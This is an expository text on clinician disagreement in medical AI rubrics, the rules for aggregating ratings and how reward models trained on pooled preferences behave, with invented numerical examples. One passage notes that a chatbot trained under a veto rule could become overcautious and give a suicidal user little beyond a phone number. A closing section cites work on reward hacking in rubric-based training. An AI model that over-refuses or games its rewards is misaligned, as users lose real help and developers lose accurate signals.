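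Kaul and Khurshid also point out that guidelines are slow to change and give general advice that may not fit a particular patient. They want benchmarks to rely more on what happened to real patients. They note that authoritative documents support about 86% of the clinical criteria, by a cautious estimate, while doctors in large studies follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Clinicians may therefore rely on guidelines when they write criteria and use more of their own judgment when they treat patients. If so, the guideline a clinician cites may not be what would guide her in practice.

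The guidance on the family criterion rests on expert consensus, and more evidence probably won't settle the disagreement soon. The honest response is to record that the clinicians expect different outcomes and that nobody knows who is right.

### Structured adjudication

The tests so far require the team to guess the cause and then check it. In structured adjudication, the raters explain their disagreement themselves:

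1. Each rater marks the response alone and writes down the reason.
2. The team shows the raters one another's marks and reasons, without names.
3. Each rater keeps or changes the mark, and records what prompted the decision.
4. The team sorts the disagreements by cause and keeps the original marks.

Schaekermann and colleagues studied this approach in 2019 with experts who classify stages of sleep, and examined why some disagreements remained afterward. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) gives examples from a project in which fact checkers and medical experts looked for errors in medical answers. In one, a medical expert had found no error but changed the verdict after reading the comments. In another, the fact checker and the medical expert still disagreed at the end. The first disagreement looks like an oversight, but a majority vote would have treated both the same way.

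It helps to ask raters what would change their minds. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians independently judged how urgently each of 667 users needed care. They could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible, so a physician who accepted either didn't have to reject one. They still split on 217 cases. For the most divided cases, adjudicators are instructed to identify the crux of the disagreement and the information that would resolve it. An answer such as "whether the pain spreads to the arm" points to missing information. If a clinician says that no further information would matter, the raters are more likely to be applying different standards.

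Some teams let a senior expert decide instead. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements about what patients' records showed and sorted them into five categories, including errors that wouldn't alter a clinical decision and conclusions that would lead to different care. This works well when the record contains the answer. But a record can't settle whether an adult's parents should know that she is suicidal. If clinicians disagree about that, the procedure would simply replace their standards with the senior clinician's. When two oncologists independently assessed 50 lung cancer cases, *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) left their disagreements unresolved and kept them as data.

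Skipping adjudication can produce a score that reflects neither expert's view. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that gave both +7 and −10 points for stopping the same medication, because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them. An answer that recommended stopping it would lose a net three points, which neither physician intended.

A changed mark doesn't prove that the first one was wrong, since people also give way to colleagues who sound confident. Hiding names reduces this pressure. Asking the rater to grade a similar case alone a month later would show whether the change had lasted.

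### Twenty clinicians and one criterion

Suppose 20 clinicians grade the answer that urges the 19-year-old to tell her family. Ten mark the criterion "involves the family appropriately" as met, and ten mark it as not met. The numbers that follow are also invented.

Three weeks later, the team asks the clinicians to mark again. Two change their marks, one in each direction, so the split is still ten to ten, and the clinicians' own inconsistency explains little of the disagreement.

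The team then adds that her parents have supported her through an earlier crisis, and 14 clinicians mark the criterion as met. When the team instead says that her father is violent, only one does, so most of the clinicians who disagreed about the original case now agree. The team asks that one clinician to check the rating in case it was a mistake.

Six clinicians still object when the parents are supportive. Two of them explain that they took "appropriately" to require a question about whether telling her parents is safe, and the answer doesn't include one. The team splits the criterion into "suggests involving the family" and "first asks whether that is safe". Both clinicians mark the first part as met and the second as not met, and so do several who had passed the answer before.

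One of the remaining four had assumed the 19-year-old could see a counsellor that night. He changes his mark when he learns that the nearest clinic is closed until Monday. Another expects that pressing young people to tell their parents makes them less likely to seek help again. She would change her mind if a good study showed otherwise, but there isn't one, so the team records an open question.

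The last two expect the advice to make the 19-year-old slightly safer, and they still object. They say that an adult who has suicidal thoughts but no plan to act on them should decide who knows. To check whether this is a settled standard, the team gives them new cases that differ only in whether the user wants her family to know. They accept the advice only when she does, and they answer the same way a month later.

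A team that had stopped at the first result might have reported that half of its clinicians held a different standard, when only two did on this criterion. Even if both came from Britain, the team couldn't attribute their standard to British culture or training.

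## How should conflicting rubric scores be combined?

Two of the 20 clinicians still objected to the answer after the team had dealt with slips, missing details, unclear wording and local facts. The team can't attribute the remaining disagreement to any of these causes, but it still has to score the answer.

The aggregation rule can determine whether the answer passes. Suppose another panel, of nine clinicians, rates it from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 9 (clearly safe), and the developer requires at least a 7. Six trained where families usually take part in care, and each gives it an 8. Three trained where the patient decides who knows, and each gives it a 2.

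| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 6, so the answer fails |
| Median | 8, so it passes |
| Majority vote | Six of nine accept it, so it passes |
| Veto by any rater | Three object, so it fails |

### Means, medians and majorities

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of raters $k$, so $\bar{y} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_r y_r$. Averaging makes sense if everyone means the same thing by each number and the steps between numbers are equally large. But experts often use numbers differently. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts' average scores differed so much on some dimensions that the same score could reflect different thresholds. On a divided panel, the mean can also be a rating that nobody gave. Its advantage is that it changes gradually. If two of the six clinicians switched from an 8 to a 2, the mean would fall from 6 to 4.

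The median is the middle rating when the ratings are put in order. It requires only that raters can tell better from worse, but it ignores how strongly the outvoted raters object. Suppose six raters give an answer an 8 and three give it a 2. The median is 8, and it would still be 8 if the three had given the answer a 7 or a 1. If two of the six switched to a 2, however, the median would drop to 2.

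A majority vote passes a response if more than half the raters accept it. The classic argument for it is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each rater is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than a single rater. When each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, and the majority of 11 is right 92%.

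Clinicians who learned the same rule from the same teachers don't make mistakes independently, so adding more of them helps much less. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. If the nine clinicians agree on the facts but apply different standards, the vote shows only which standard is more common on the panel.

### A criterion that cancels out

Teams can also average the points when several experts write one rubric. Suppose half of the clinicians give "urges her to involve her family" +5 points and the other half give it −5. The average is 0, so the criterion disappears as if nobody cared about it, even though every clinician thought it was important. Akyürek and colleagues let their experts use any whole number from −10 to 10 except 0, presumably because a criterion worth nothing doesn't belong in a rubric.

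The table compares two answers to the 19-year-old. Both tell her how to get urgent help (+8), and neither says it comes from an AI (+3).

| | Urges her to tell her family | Leaves her family out |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric with +5 for family | 13/16 = 0.81 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Rubric with −5 for family | 3/11 = 0.27 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Rubric with the points averaged | 8/11 = 0.73 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Average of the first two scores | 0.54 | 0.61 |

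Every clinician thinks one answer is much better than the other, but averaging the rubric's points gives both answers the same score. Averaging the clinicians' scores instead favours the answer that leaves her family out. This is a side effect of the formula, which divides by the positive points only. The +5 raises the maximum score and the −5 doesn't, so the group that assigned the −5 has more influence.

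As a precaution, the team can record the average size of the points, ignoring the sign, next to the ordinary average. This second average would be 5 for the family criterion and 0 for one that nobody cares about, so the team would know to discuss or split the family criterion rather than delete it.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Majority votes have a different problem, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose three raters agree that a response is safe only if it offers adequate help and respects confidentiality.

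| | Adequate help? | Respects confidentiality? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The response passes if the team votes on each criterion but fails if it votes on the verdict, even though each rater is consistent. This is an example of the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent set of judgments, treat all raters equally, settle each question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent result. A team has to give up at least one of these properties.

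Most AI rubrics combine the raters' marks on each criterion first and then compute the verdict from the results. This makes the reasons for a score easy to inspect, but a response can pass even though most of the clinicians would refuse to send it. Having the raters vote on the verdict prevents this, but the developer can then learn that a response is unsafe while majorities find nothing wrong with either the help or the confidentiality, so it's unclear what to fix. Asking raters for an overall verdict as well as their marks takes little extra work, and the team can review the responses where the two results conflict.

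### Vetoes by raters, groups and criteria

Under a veto, a response passes only if every rater accepts it. This makes sense when perhaps only one attentive clinician would notice a danger, and missing it would be much worse than rejecting a harmless response. But larger panels reject more harmless responses. If each rater independently rejects 5% of them, a panel of $k$ raters rejects $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 14% with three raters and 54% with 15.

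Giving the veto to groups instead of individual raters avoids most mistaken rejections. Suppose the team divides the 15 raters into three groups of five, by country or tradition, and rejects a response only when most raters in at least one group object. The team would then reject about 0.3% of harmless responses because of rating slips alone, and raters from one tradition who consistently object could still block a response. The developer has to decide which groups get a veto, and each added group increases the number of rejections.

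A rubric can also let failure on one criterion veto the whole response. In an ordinary weighted sum, good marks elsewhere can make up for a dangerous error. The threshold used by Zheng and colleagues only partly solves this problem. A response earns nothing if it meets fewer than ten of the 30 criteria, and earns more with each criterion from the tenth on. They chose ten because answers written by physicians met 10.2 criteria on average. A response that failed only the criterion on emergency care would still earn 95% of the maximum.

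Dhole and colleagues turn rubrics into short computer programs, which can include prerequisites and overrides. In one of their examples, a mention of a penicillin allergy triggers a penalty for recommending amoxicillin without a warning. A similar override could reject any answer that gives a crisis number that no longer works, however good the rest of the answer is.

### When disagreement looks like unreliability

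The rules so far count every rater equally. Dawid-Skene estimation, which the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. For safe-or-unsafe marks, *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. Guess how often each rater marks truly safe responses as safe and truly unsafe ones as unsafe.
2. Use these rates to calculate the probability $q$ that each response is safe.
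3. Recalculate each rater's rates as if those probabilities were the truth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If $m_r$ is rater $r$'s mark, the probability in step 2 is

$$q = \frac{\prod_r P(m_r \mid \text{safe})}{\prod_r P(m_r \mid \text{safe}) + \prod_r P(m_r \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

The method infers accuracy from agreement among raters, so nobody has to supply the right answers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes this as "a popularity contest for labels". It handles careless raters well because they disagree with everyone else at random.

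But the method assumes that each response has one true label, and a consistent minority violates that assumption. Suppose ten clinicians mark 100 responses. All agree that 40 are safe and 40 are unsafe. The other 20 press a user to tell her family. The seven clinicians from one tradition consider these safe, and the three from another consider them unsafe. All ten are equally careful, and each makes accidental errors on 5% of their marks.

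The seven outnumber the three, so the method settles on "safe" for the 20 disputed responses and estimates these error rates:

| | The seven | The three |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a "safe" response as unsafe | 5% | 35% |
| Mark an "unsafe" response as safe | 5% | 5% |

Of the 60 responses that now count as safe, the three raters mark 21, or 35%, as unsafe. They mark 2 of the 40 undisputed responses unsafe by mistake and 19 of the 20 disputed ones unsafe because of their standard.

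The developer then sends a new response to three of these clinicians. One of the seven marks it safe, and two of the three mark it unsafe. A majority vote would reject it. Dawid-Skene gives

$$q = \frac{0.95 \times 0.35 \times 0.35}{0.95 \times 0.35 \times 0.35 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 0.72$$

so it labels the response safe.

The discount also applies to topics on which the two traditions agree. If one of the seven marks a response unsafe because the crisis number it gives is out of service, the odds that it is unsafe rise 19-fold (0.95/0.05). If one of the three does so for the same reason, the odds rise only 2.7-fold (0.95/0.35), so it takes all three to match one of the seven.

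Developers can give the method some trusted answers to start from. *VGGSounder* (2025), a project on labelling sounds and images in videos, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and gave its in-house experts heavy initial weight. This helps when the trusted answers are facts, but on a question such as whether to involve families, it would favour the tradition of whoever wrote the answers.

A better safeguard is to check whether a rater's supposed errors cluster on one topic. For each of the three raters, 19 of the 21 false alarms concern families, a pattern that careless marking wouldn't produce. The team could then estimate reliability within each tradition and keep two labels for each disputed response.

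### Correcting for strict raters

A many-facet Rasch model extends the Rasch model introduced earlier to rating scales. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to scores for summaries. In the notation used for the earlier model, it is

$$\log \frac{P(y = n+1)}{P(y = n)} = v_i - s_r - d_c - \tau_n$$

This version replaces the group term with $\tau_n$, which is how hard it is to get from a rating of $n$ to $n+1$. The team reports $v_i$, the quality adjusted for who did the grading.

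Suppose two chatbots produce answers of quality 1, raters mark each answer pass or fail, and the model's other terms are 0. A lenient rater ($s = -1$) would pass 88% of the answers, and a strict one ($s = 1$) would pass 50%. The model can still estimate equal quality for both chatbots, as long as enough responses have raters in common to link the two.

This works if a rater is equally strict about everything. In the example of 100 responses, the seven clinicians each mark about 59 as safe and the three each mark about 41, so the model would estimate that the three are stricter. It would then adjust for their strictness on all 100 responses, including the 80 on which the traditions agree.

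*Rating the Raters* recommends treating a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the concept, rather than a reason to adjust the model until it fits. Here the poor fit would be concentrated in the 20 responses about families.

### Keeping the whole distribution

A team can also keep the share of raters who gave each rating instead of choosing one label. For the panel of nine, it would report that 67% rated the answer 8 and 33% rated it 2. *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer and colleagues' benchmark of how urgently people need care, uses a single label for its clearer cases and the distribution for its ambiguous ones.

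The four levels of urgency are monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. To sort the cases, the researchers take every pair of physicians who judged a case, square the number of levels between their answers, and average the results. A case is ambiguous if the average exceeds 0.75. For cases on which no physician chose two neighbouring levels, the rule works like this:

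| Judgments of five physicians | Average squared distance | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Three say 24 to 48 hours, two say emergency now | 0.6 | Consensus |
| Four say 24 to 48 hours, one says monitor at home | 1.6 | Ambiguous |

The rule is sensitive to one physician's strong disagreement. But a three-to-two split between neighbouring levels counts as consensus, so the benchmark marks a model wrong for agreeing with the two physicians who would send the person to an emergency department.

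On the ambiguous cases, the researchers queried each model five times and compared the spread of its answers with the physicians' judgments. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for the order of the levels. If half the physicians say "within weeks" and half say "emergency now", a model that always outputs "24 to 48 hours" has a distance of 1, and one that always outputs "monitor at home" has a distance of 2. The other measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, ignores the order and gives both models the worst possible score. The 12 models' Wasserstein distances ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, so their answers were typically almost a full level away from the physicians' judgments.

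On the hardest cases, a single label would have been a poor substitute for the full distribution of scores. Another physician reviewed 20 of the cases that most divided the panel and agreed with the panel's median on only six.

However, a chatbot can match the distribution without giving good advice. If 60% of physicians would send someone to an emergency department and 40% would wait, a chatbot that randomly told 40% of such users to wait would match the distribution perfectly. But each user gets only one answer, and hearing what the decision depends on would help them more. The distribution also describes only the 20 emergency physicians who supplied it, all at one medical centre in New York.

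### How medicine handles divided panels

Medicine has dealt with divided panels for decades. One method is Delphi, which RAND, an American research institute, developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. For *Mental Health First Aid guidelines for helping a suicidal person*, Colucci, Kelly and colleagues (2010) took 34 Filipino clinicians through three rounds and kept the actions that enough of them endorsed. A Japanese study with the same title ended with 56 agreed statements. This process produces clear advice, but a reader of the finished guideline can't tell an action that split the panel from one that everybody rejected.

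*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes a method from the 1980s that shows which cases divide the raters. A panel rates hundreds or thousands of indications, which are detailed descriptions of patients who might have a procedure. The scale runs from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse). The panellists first rate at home. They then meet, see how their ratings compare with everyone else's, discuss the disagreements and rate again individually. The moderator does not push for consensus, because the aim is to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding.

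If the panel agrees, an indication is appropriate when the median is 7 to 9 and inappropriate when it is 1 to 3. It is uncertain if the median is 4 to 6 or if the panel disagrees. By the classic definition, a panel of nine disagrees when at least three members rate the indication 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The minimum at each end rises to four members for a panel of 12 and five for a panel of 15.

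A newer definition compares the spread of the middle ratings with a threshold. If $L$ and $U$ are the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, the panel disagrees when

$$U - L > 2.35 + 1.5 \times \left|5 - \frac{L+U}{2}\right|$$

The threshold rises as the ratings move away from the middle of the scale, so ratings that lean toward one end have to be more spread out for the panel to count as divided.

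The two definitions give different results for the nine clinicians who rated the answer to the 19-year-old. Three rated it 2 and six rated it 8, so the panel disagrees under the classic definition and the answer is uncertain. Under the newer definition, $L$ is 4.4 and $U$ is 8. The spread of 3.6 is below the threshold of 4.15, so the panel doesn't disagree and the answer is appropriate.

Fitch and colleagues give a similar example, in which eight of 12 panellists rate a procedure at the low end and four at the high end. They favour the newer definition, under which the four high ratings don't count as disagreement. That is reasonable if the four panellists don't share a tradition, but the formula can't account for it if they do.

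Other teams use a lower threshold for disagreement. In *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data*, a panel disagrees if at least 20% of the ratings fall outside the third of the scale that contains the median, so two of nine raters would be enough.

### The same indications in different countries

Brook, Kosecoff and colleagues (1988), in *Diagnosis and Treatment of Coronary Disease*, asked a US panel and a UK panel to rate the same indications for two heart procedures. The American panel considered more of them appropriate, though the two panels tended to rank them in the same order. The researchers then applied each panel's ratings to the records of real patients, and found that 13% of the bypass operations had been inappropriate by the American ratings and 35% by the British ratings.

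Much of this difference came from one panel generally scoring higher than the other, which mattered because the method uses cut-offs. The British panel also gave more weight to symptoms and to how much medication patients had already tried.

Each panel had only nine doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Much of Heart Surgery Done in U.S. Deemed Unnecessary*, so the gap could come from who happened to be on them. A later experiment, described by Fitch and colleagues, makes this less likely. Researchers randomly assigned experts to three parallel panels and found good reliability for heart procedures. Reliability was less than adequate for hysterectomy, so a comparison of two national panels on hysterectomy would be harder to interpret.

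In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001) had a panel of 13 surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rate 842 indications. Surgeons rated bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher than cardiologists did, and rated angioplasty, which cardiologists perform, 0.64 to 1.22 points lower. The researchers found no systematic difference between countries, but with an average of fewer than three doctors per country, they could easily have missed one. The panellists also met, and discussion may have brought their ratings closer together.

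Moderators of these panels remind panellists to imagine an average patient who sees an average doctor in an average hospital. This standardisation removes many local facts from the ratings, which makes them easier to compare but less useful to a particular patient.

For *ESTES recommendations for the treatment of polytrauma*, a European guideline on severe injuries, delegates rated how appropriate each recommendation was and separately said whether they could apply it in their own practice. This let the organisers tell whether a low rating reflected a medical objection or a regional obstacle. They dropped some recommendations that most countries couldn't apply, even if those were useful in the others.

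### A common core with local criteria

A rubric can keep such criteria by separating a core that applies everywhere from a local part that depends on where the user lives. The core might require a working route to urgent help and rule out insults. The local part might cover the right emergency number and the rules on who can see the user's records.

One way to find the core is to ask panels in several countries about the same items. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* compared endorsement rates across six Delphi studies, including ones from Sri Lanka, Japan, India and the Philippines. Actions that every panel endorses belong in the core, and those that only some endorse may belong in the local part.

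Zheng and colleagues' benchmark for China has a related structure. Its rubrics draw on 73 shared criteria covering areas such as safety, communication and compliance with local regulations. Physicians add criteria for each case, based partly on local practice. About 42% of the benchmark's 75,000 criteria appear in only one case. A developer could adapt the benchmark for another country by replacing the regulatory criteria and reviewing the clinical ones.

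Requiring some of the same criteria in every rubric doesn't make experts agree about the rest. Shah and colleagues required every rubric to have one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, but their clinicians' rubrics still produced quite different rankings of the notes.

Sharing more of a rubric's structure raises agreement, at least among language models. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the correlation between models' scores rose from about 0.24 when each model wrote its own rubric to about 0.62 as they shared more of the structure. Most of the gain came from using the same dimensions. However, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the most disputed criteria made LLM graders agree more with one another but not with humans. Its procedure reports the remaining disagreement instead of continuing to edit the rubric to remove it.

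The local part works best for local facts. Differences in standards, such as whether to involve the family, are harder to assign to a place. If the +5 rubric applied in Pakistan and the −5 rubric in Canada, the answer that urges the 19-year-old to tell her family would score 0.81 in Lahore and 0.27 in Toronto, even though in both cities she is afraid of her parents finding out. A criterion that rewards asking her what she wants would account for that fear, and clinicians from both traditions might accept it.

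### Missed harms, needless refusals and cost

Different rules for combining scores lead to different kinds of mistakes. Suppose three clinicians check each response. Each flags 80% of the dangers she can recognise and mistakenly flags 10% of all other responses. All three can recognise some dangers, but only one can recognise others, such as the risk that the user's family will punish them, because she has seen it happen.

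| Rule | Misses a danger all three recognise | Misses a danger only one recognises | Rejects a harmless response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician, chosen at random | 20% | 67% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 85% | 3% |
| Veto by any of three | 1% | 16% | 27% |

Majority voting works well when every clinician can recognise the danger. When only one of three can, it does worse than using the rating of one clinician chosen at random, because the other two usually outvote her. For pass-or-fail marks, the median gives the same result as a majority vote. Dawid-Skene can give her rating even less weight if she has often raised such objections before.

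A veto catches most of these dangers but rejects more than a quarter of harmless responses. That is also risky, because a chatbot trained to avoid everything any clinician dislikes might give a suicidal person little more than a phone number.

*AcuityBench* shows why a developer should count the two kinds of error separately. On clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended too little urgency 7% of the time when it had to choose a level, and 26% of the time when it answered in conversation. Recommendations of too much urgency fell from 8% to 3%. A developer who saw only a single accuracy figure would know that the model did worse in conversation, but not that its errors had become more dangerous.

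Discussing every response on which the three clinicians split would avoid many errors of both kinds, but they would have to discuss 27% of harmless responses and 83% of those with a danger that only one of them recognises. A full RAND/UCLA panel takes more expert time. If 14 experts meet for two eight-hour days to rate 600 indications, each indication takes about 22 minutes of their combined time, not counting the first round at home.

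Keeping the distribution of scores requires more raters, though they don't have to meet. If 30% of clinicians would object to an answer, a panel of five has a 17% chance of including none of them. With 20 raters, the chance is below 0.1%.

Shah and colleagues estimate that rubrics written by language models cost about a thousandth as much as clinicians' rubrics. In their later experiments, the models' rubrics agreed with a clinician's ranking slightly better than another clinician's did (Kendall's tau of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43). These averages don't show whose judgment the models' rubrics follow when clinicians from different traditions disagree.

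## What does a reward model learn from experts who disagree?

A developer can train a reward model on clinicians' separate choices between pairs of answers, without first combining their marks into one label. The training then combines the choices using an aggregation rule that is implicit in the mathematics, though nobody picks it.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing $x$ over $y$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

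$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x) - r(y) = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, and a gap of 2.2 means a 90% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose answer $x$ gives the 19-year-old a crisis number and urges her to tell her family, while answer $y$ gives the same number but doesn't mention her family. Of the clinicians who compare them, 60% come from a tradition in which clinicians choose $x$ nine times out of ten, and the other 40% from one in which they choose it one time in ten.

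| Choices used in training | Share for $x$ | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| First tradition only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second tradition only | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone | 58% | 0.32 |

The pooled share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58, which gives a reward gap of 0.32. The gap would be the same if every clinician were almost indifferent and chose $x$ 58% of the time. An ordinary reward model has no record of who made each choice, so it can't distinguish mild agreement from strong disagreement.

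The gap also depends on who the developer recruits. If the two traditions swapped their numbers of raters, the gap would be −0.32, and the reward model would score $y$ higher.

Choices have an advantage over ratings because they don't depend on how strict the rater is. A strict clinician and a lenient one will make the same choices if they rank the answers in the same order. Clinicians who rank the answers differently will still disagree on some choices.

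### Why a small gap can produce a one-sided chatbot

Jafari and colleagues call aggregated labels "arithmetic compromises". The phrase fits an average rating that no clinician gave, though it could mislead people about what happens in training. The gap of 0.32 is a compromise between two sets of scores, but it doesn't lead the chatbot to write something halfway between $x$ and $y$.

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting version. If $\pi_0$ is how often the starting version writes an answer, $\pi$ is how often the trained one does, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

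$$\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(y)} = \frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)} \, e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\lambda}$$

For a chatbot that starts out writing $x$ and $y$ equally often, a gap of 0.32 has these effects:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | How often the trained chatbot writes $x$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

With a weak penalty, nearly every user gets $x$, the answer that 40% of the clinicians usually reject.

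Real models also seem to narrow their answers during training. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of real people. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers (0 means identical) rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Most of the other models tested changed in the same direction. This training involves more than a reward model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

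A compromise can still win if both traditions score it highly enough. Suppose answer $z$ gives the crisis number and asks the 19-year-old whether there is anyone she would feel safe telling. Each tradition scores its favourite answer at 2.2, the other tradition's favourite at 0, and $z$ at 1.8. The pooled clinicians would then choose $z$ over $x$ 58% of the time and over $y$ 68% of the time. If both traditions scored $z$ at only 1.1, halfway between their scores for $x$ and $y$, $x$ would still win. The chatbot also has to write something like $z$ during training before the reward can reinforce it.

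### The Borda count

A rater's tradition affects their choices, but the reward model doesn't receive that information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. The paper proves that when hidden context exists, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of choices it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

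The Borda count can depend on answers that nobody wants. Suppose the developer adds answer $w$, a colder version of $y$, and clinicians now choose consistently. The first tradition, still 60%, ranks the answers $x$, $y$, $w$, and the second ranks them $y$, $w$, $x$.

| | Against $x$ | Against $y$ | Against $w$ | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $y$ | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
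| $w$ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most clinicians prefer $x$ to each of the other answers, but the reward model ranks $y$ first. Without $w$, it would have ranked $x$ first. So the set of answers that a developer shows to raters can determine which side's answer the model ranks first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If raters from the first tradition pretended to prefer $w$ to $y$, the count for $y$ would fall to 40%, the count for $w$ would rise to 50%, and $x$ would win with 60%.

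The Borda count can also differ from average utility, which is the average benefit people get from an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. With invented numbers, the example works like this:

| | 80% of users (high income) | 20% of users (low income) | Average utility | Share preferring it |
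|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 80% |

The reward model favours leaving the grant out, because a choice doesn't record how much is at stake. No algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from choices like these, however many it receives. Training on numerical ratings would recover it if the ratings measured utility accurately, but ratings bring back the problem of strict and lenient raters. Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

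The Borda count and average utility rank answers in the same order under some conditions. The main condition is that hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. This reasonably describes raters' slips. But a difference of standard affects particular answers, such as those that press a user to tell her family, so more data won't cancel it out.

### How far can training fall short?

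*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a training method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means people could have been twice as well off on average.

In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))})$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer.

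An example in the spirit of their proof shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let $\beta$ be 5. For 20% of people, answer $a$ has a utility of 1 and every other answer has a utility of 0. For the remaining 80%, $a$ has a utility of 0 and every other answer has a utility of 0.1. The first group chooses $a$ over another answer 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so $a$ wins about half of its comparisons. Every other answer also wins about half. The choices therefore can't be used to identify $a$, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. If there are many answers, any method will almost certainly pick one of the others, which gives people 2.5 times less utility on average than $a$ would.

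When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 when $\beta$ is 5. Standard training with a reward model, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has a higher worst case. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting version, its distortion is at most the square of that bound, or 6.4. With the penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

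The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the ones the chatbot writes. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are of $a$ or $b$ with a third answer, $c$, which the chatbot rarely writes. The reward model will fit those comparisons at the expense of the few between $a$ and $b$. But in practice the chatbot has to choose between $a$ and $b$, and the reward model may rank them in the wrong order.

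An alternative called Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst case. It chooses a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, rather than giving each answer a score. In the example with $w$, it would choose $x$, which beats both other answers, so adding $w$ would make no difference. But every user would still get the same answer.

Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose for themselves, but clinicians choose for someone else, so their "utility" is their opinion of what is good for that person. An answer with high average utility among clinicians could still be bad for the user if most of them have misjudged the user's situation.

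### Disagreement in rubric rewards

A developer who uses rubric scores as rewards avoids pairwise choices, but disagreement still enters the reward through the criteria, the points, the scoring formula and the grader.

The effect of the formula is easy to overlook. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one that also rewards a response for avoiding negative criteria, and divides by the total size of all the points:

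$$R = \frac{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i z_i + \sum_{p_i<0} |p_i| (1 - z_i)}{\sum_i |p_i|}$$

In the earlier example, half of the clinicians gave +5 for urging the 19-year-old to involve her family and the other half gave −5. Under the usual formula, the answer that urged her to involve them averaged 0.54 and the answer that left them out averaged 0.61, so training would have discouraged urging her. Under this formula, each group scores its preferred answer at 0.81 and the other at 0.50, so both answers average 0.66 and training doesn't favour either.

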